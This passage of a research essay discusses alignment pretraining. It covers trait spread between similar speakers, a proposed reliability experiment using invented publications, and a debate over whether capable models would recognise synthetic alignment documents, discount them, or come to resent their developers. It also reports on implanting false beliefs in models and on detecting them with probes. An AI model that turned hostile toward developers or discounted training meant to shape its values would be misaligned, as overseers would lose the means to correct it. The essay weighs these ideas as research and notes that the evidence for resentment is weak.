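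In further experiments, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. The assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit, but it picked up more of the dismissive characters' habit when a system prompt made the model unhelpful. The habits have nothing to do with helpfulness, so the model must have linked them to a type of speaker and carried them over to other speakers of that type.

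This is close to the grouping that the persona hypothesis describes, and it happened in large models on natural language. It supports the idea that traits spread between speakers who resemble each other, but the resemblance was in personality, not accuracy. A similar experiment on truthfulness would need characters who are reliably right or wrong about several subjects and are otherwise alike.

The same test could also use a real pretraining corpus. An experimenter could add articles from ten invented publications about invented towns, companies and diseases, with five accurate on every subject and five on none. Some publications of each kind would not cover diseases for most of the training, and would then make new, conflicting claims about them. The experimenter would measure whose claims the model absorbs, and compare the result with a corpus in which the publications' records are crossed.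 This needn't take much computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, but they also obtained large effects by training an existing model on just one billion additional tokens, which by simple proportion would take about 36 hours. A negative result would be inconclusive, given the disagreement about timing.

### Would a model recognise the documents as fabricated?

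A speculative forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, describes a possible flaw in this design. Language models are good at inferring where a text comes from. Synthetic documents have a recognisable style, and nothing else in the corpus refers to the events in them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments with tags suggest that models can learn to absorb less from some kinds of document than from others. A sufficiently capable model might therefore treat the added documents as fabrications. The post also suggests that the assistant could come to resent developers who tried to give it a false picture of the world.

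In the discussion below the post, one commenter, apparently involved in the work on alignment pretraining, points out that there is no empirical evidence for resentment. The commenter sees no reason why a model would resent early training more than the post-training that every assistant goes through, and adds that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The post's author agrees with this suggestion. Another commenter doubts that a model would single out these documents, since developers use synthetic text for many purposes and no corpus is a neutral sample of the world. The author answers that exercises for teaching a skill are different from documents that seem to describe the world.

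Much of the disagreement is about fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues, in which the apparent credibility of a document's sources hardly mattered. Other results from the same paper also count against the objection. When the researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, it gave up only slightly more of its implanted beliefs. The method of implanting beliefs worked better in larger models, and it still worked when a model knew about it.

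However, the researchers also implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in an eight-billion-parameter model and trained linear probes to tell false statements from true ones. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. So a model can represent an implanted falsehood differently from ordinary knowledge, though not necessarily because it disbelieves the claim. The probes may have responded to a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

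The post suggests that as models learn more about the world, they may treat more synthetic documents the way this model treated implausible claims. It also notes that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for each claim, while the alignment documents total 11 billion tokens, so results at one scale may not hold at the other.

Discounting seems a realistic concern, both for alignment and for experiments on truthfulness. If a model treated all machine-written documents as one unreliable source, it might ignore differences between the invented publications, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it doesn't track reliability. Repeating part of the experiment with human-written documents would help detect this. Resentment is much more speculative. The model would have to recognise the documents, form a view of why developers added them, and adopt a hostile character in response,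 and the post's author admits that the evidence for this is weak.
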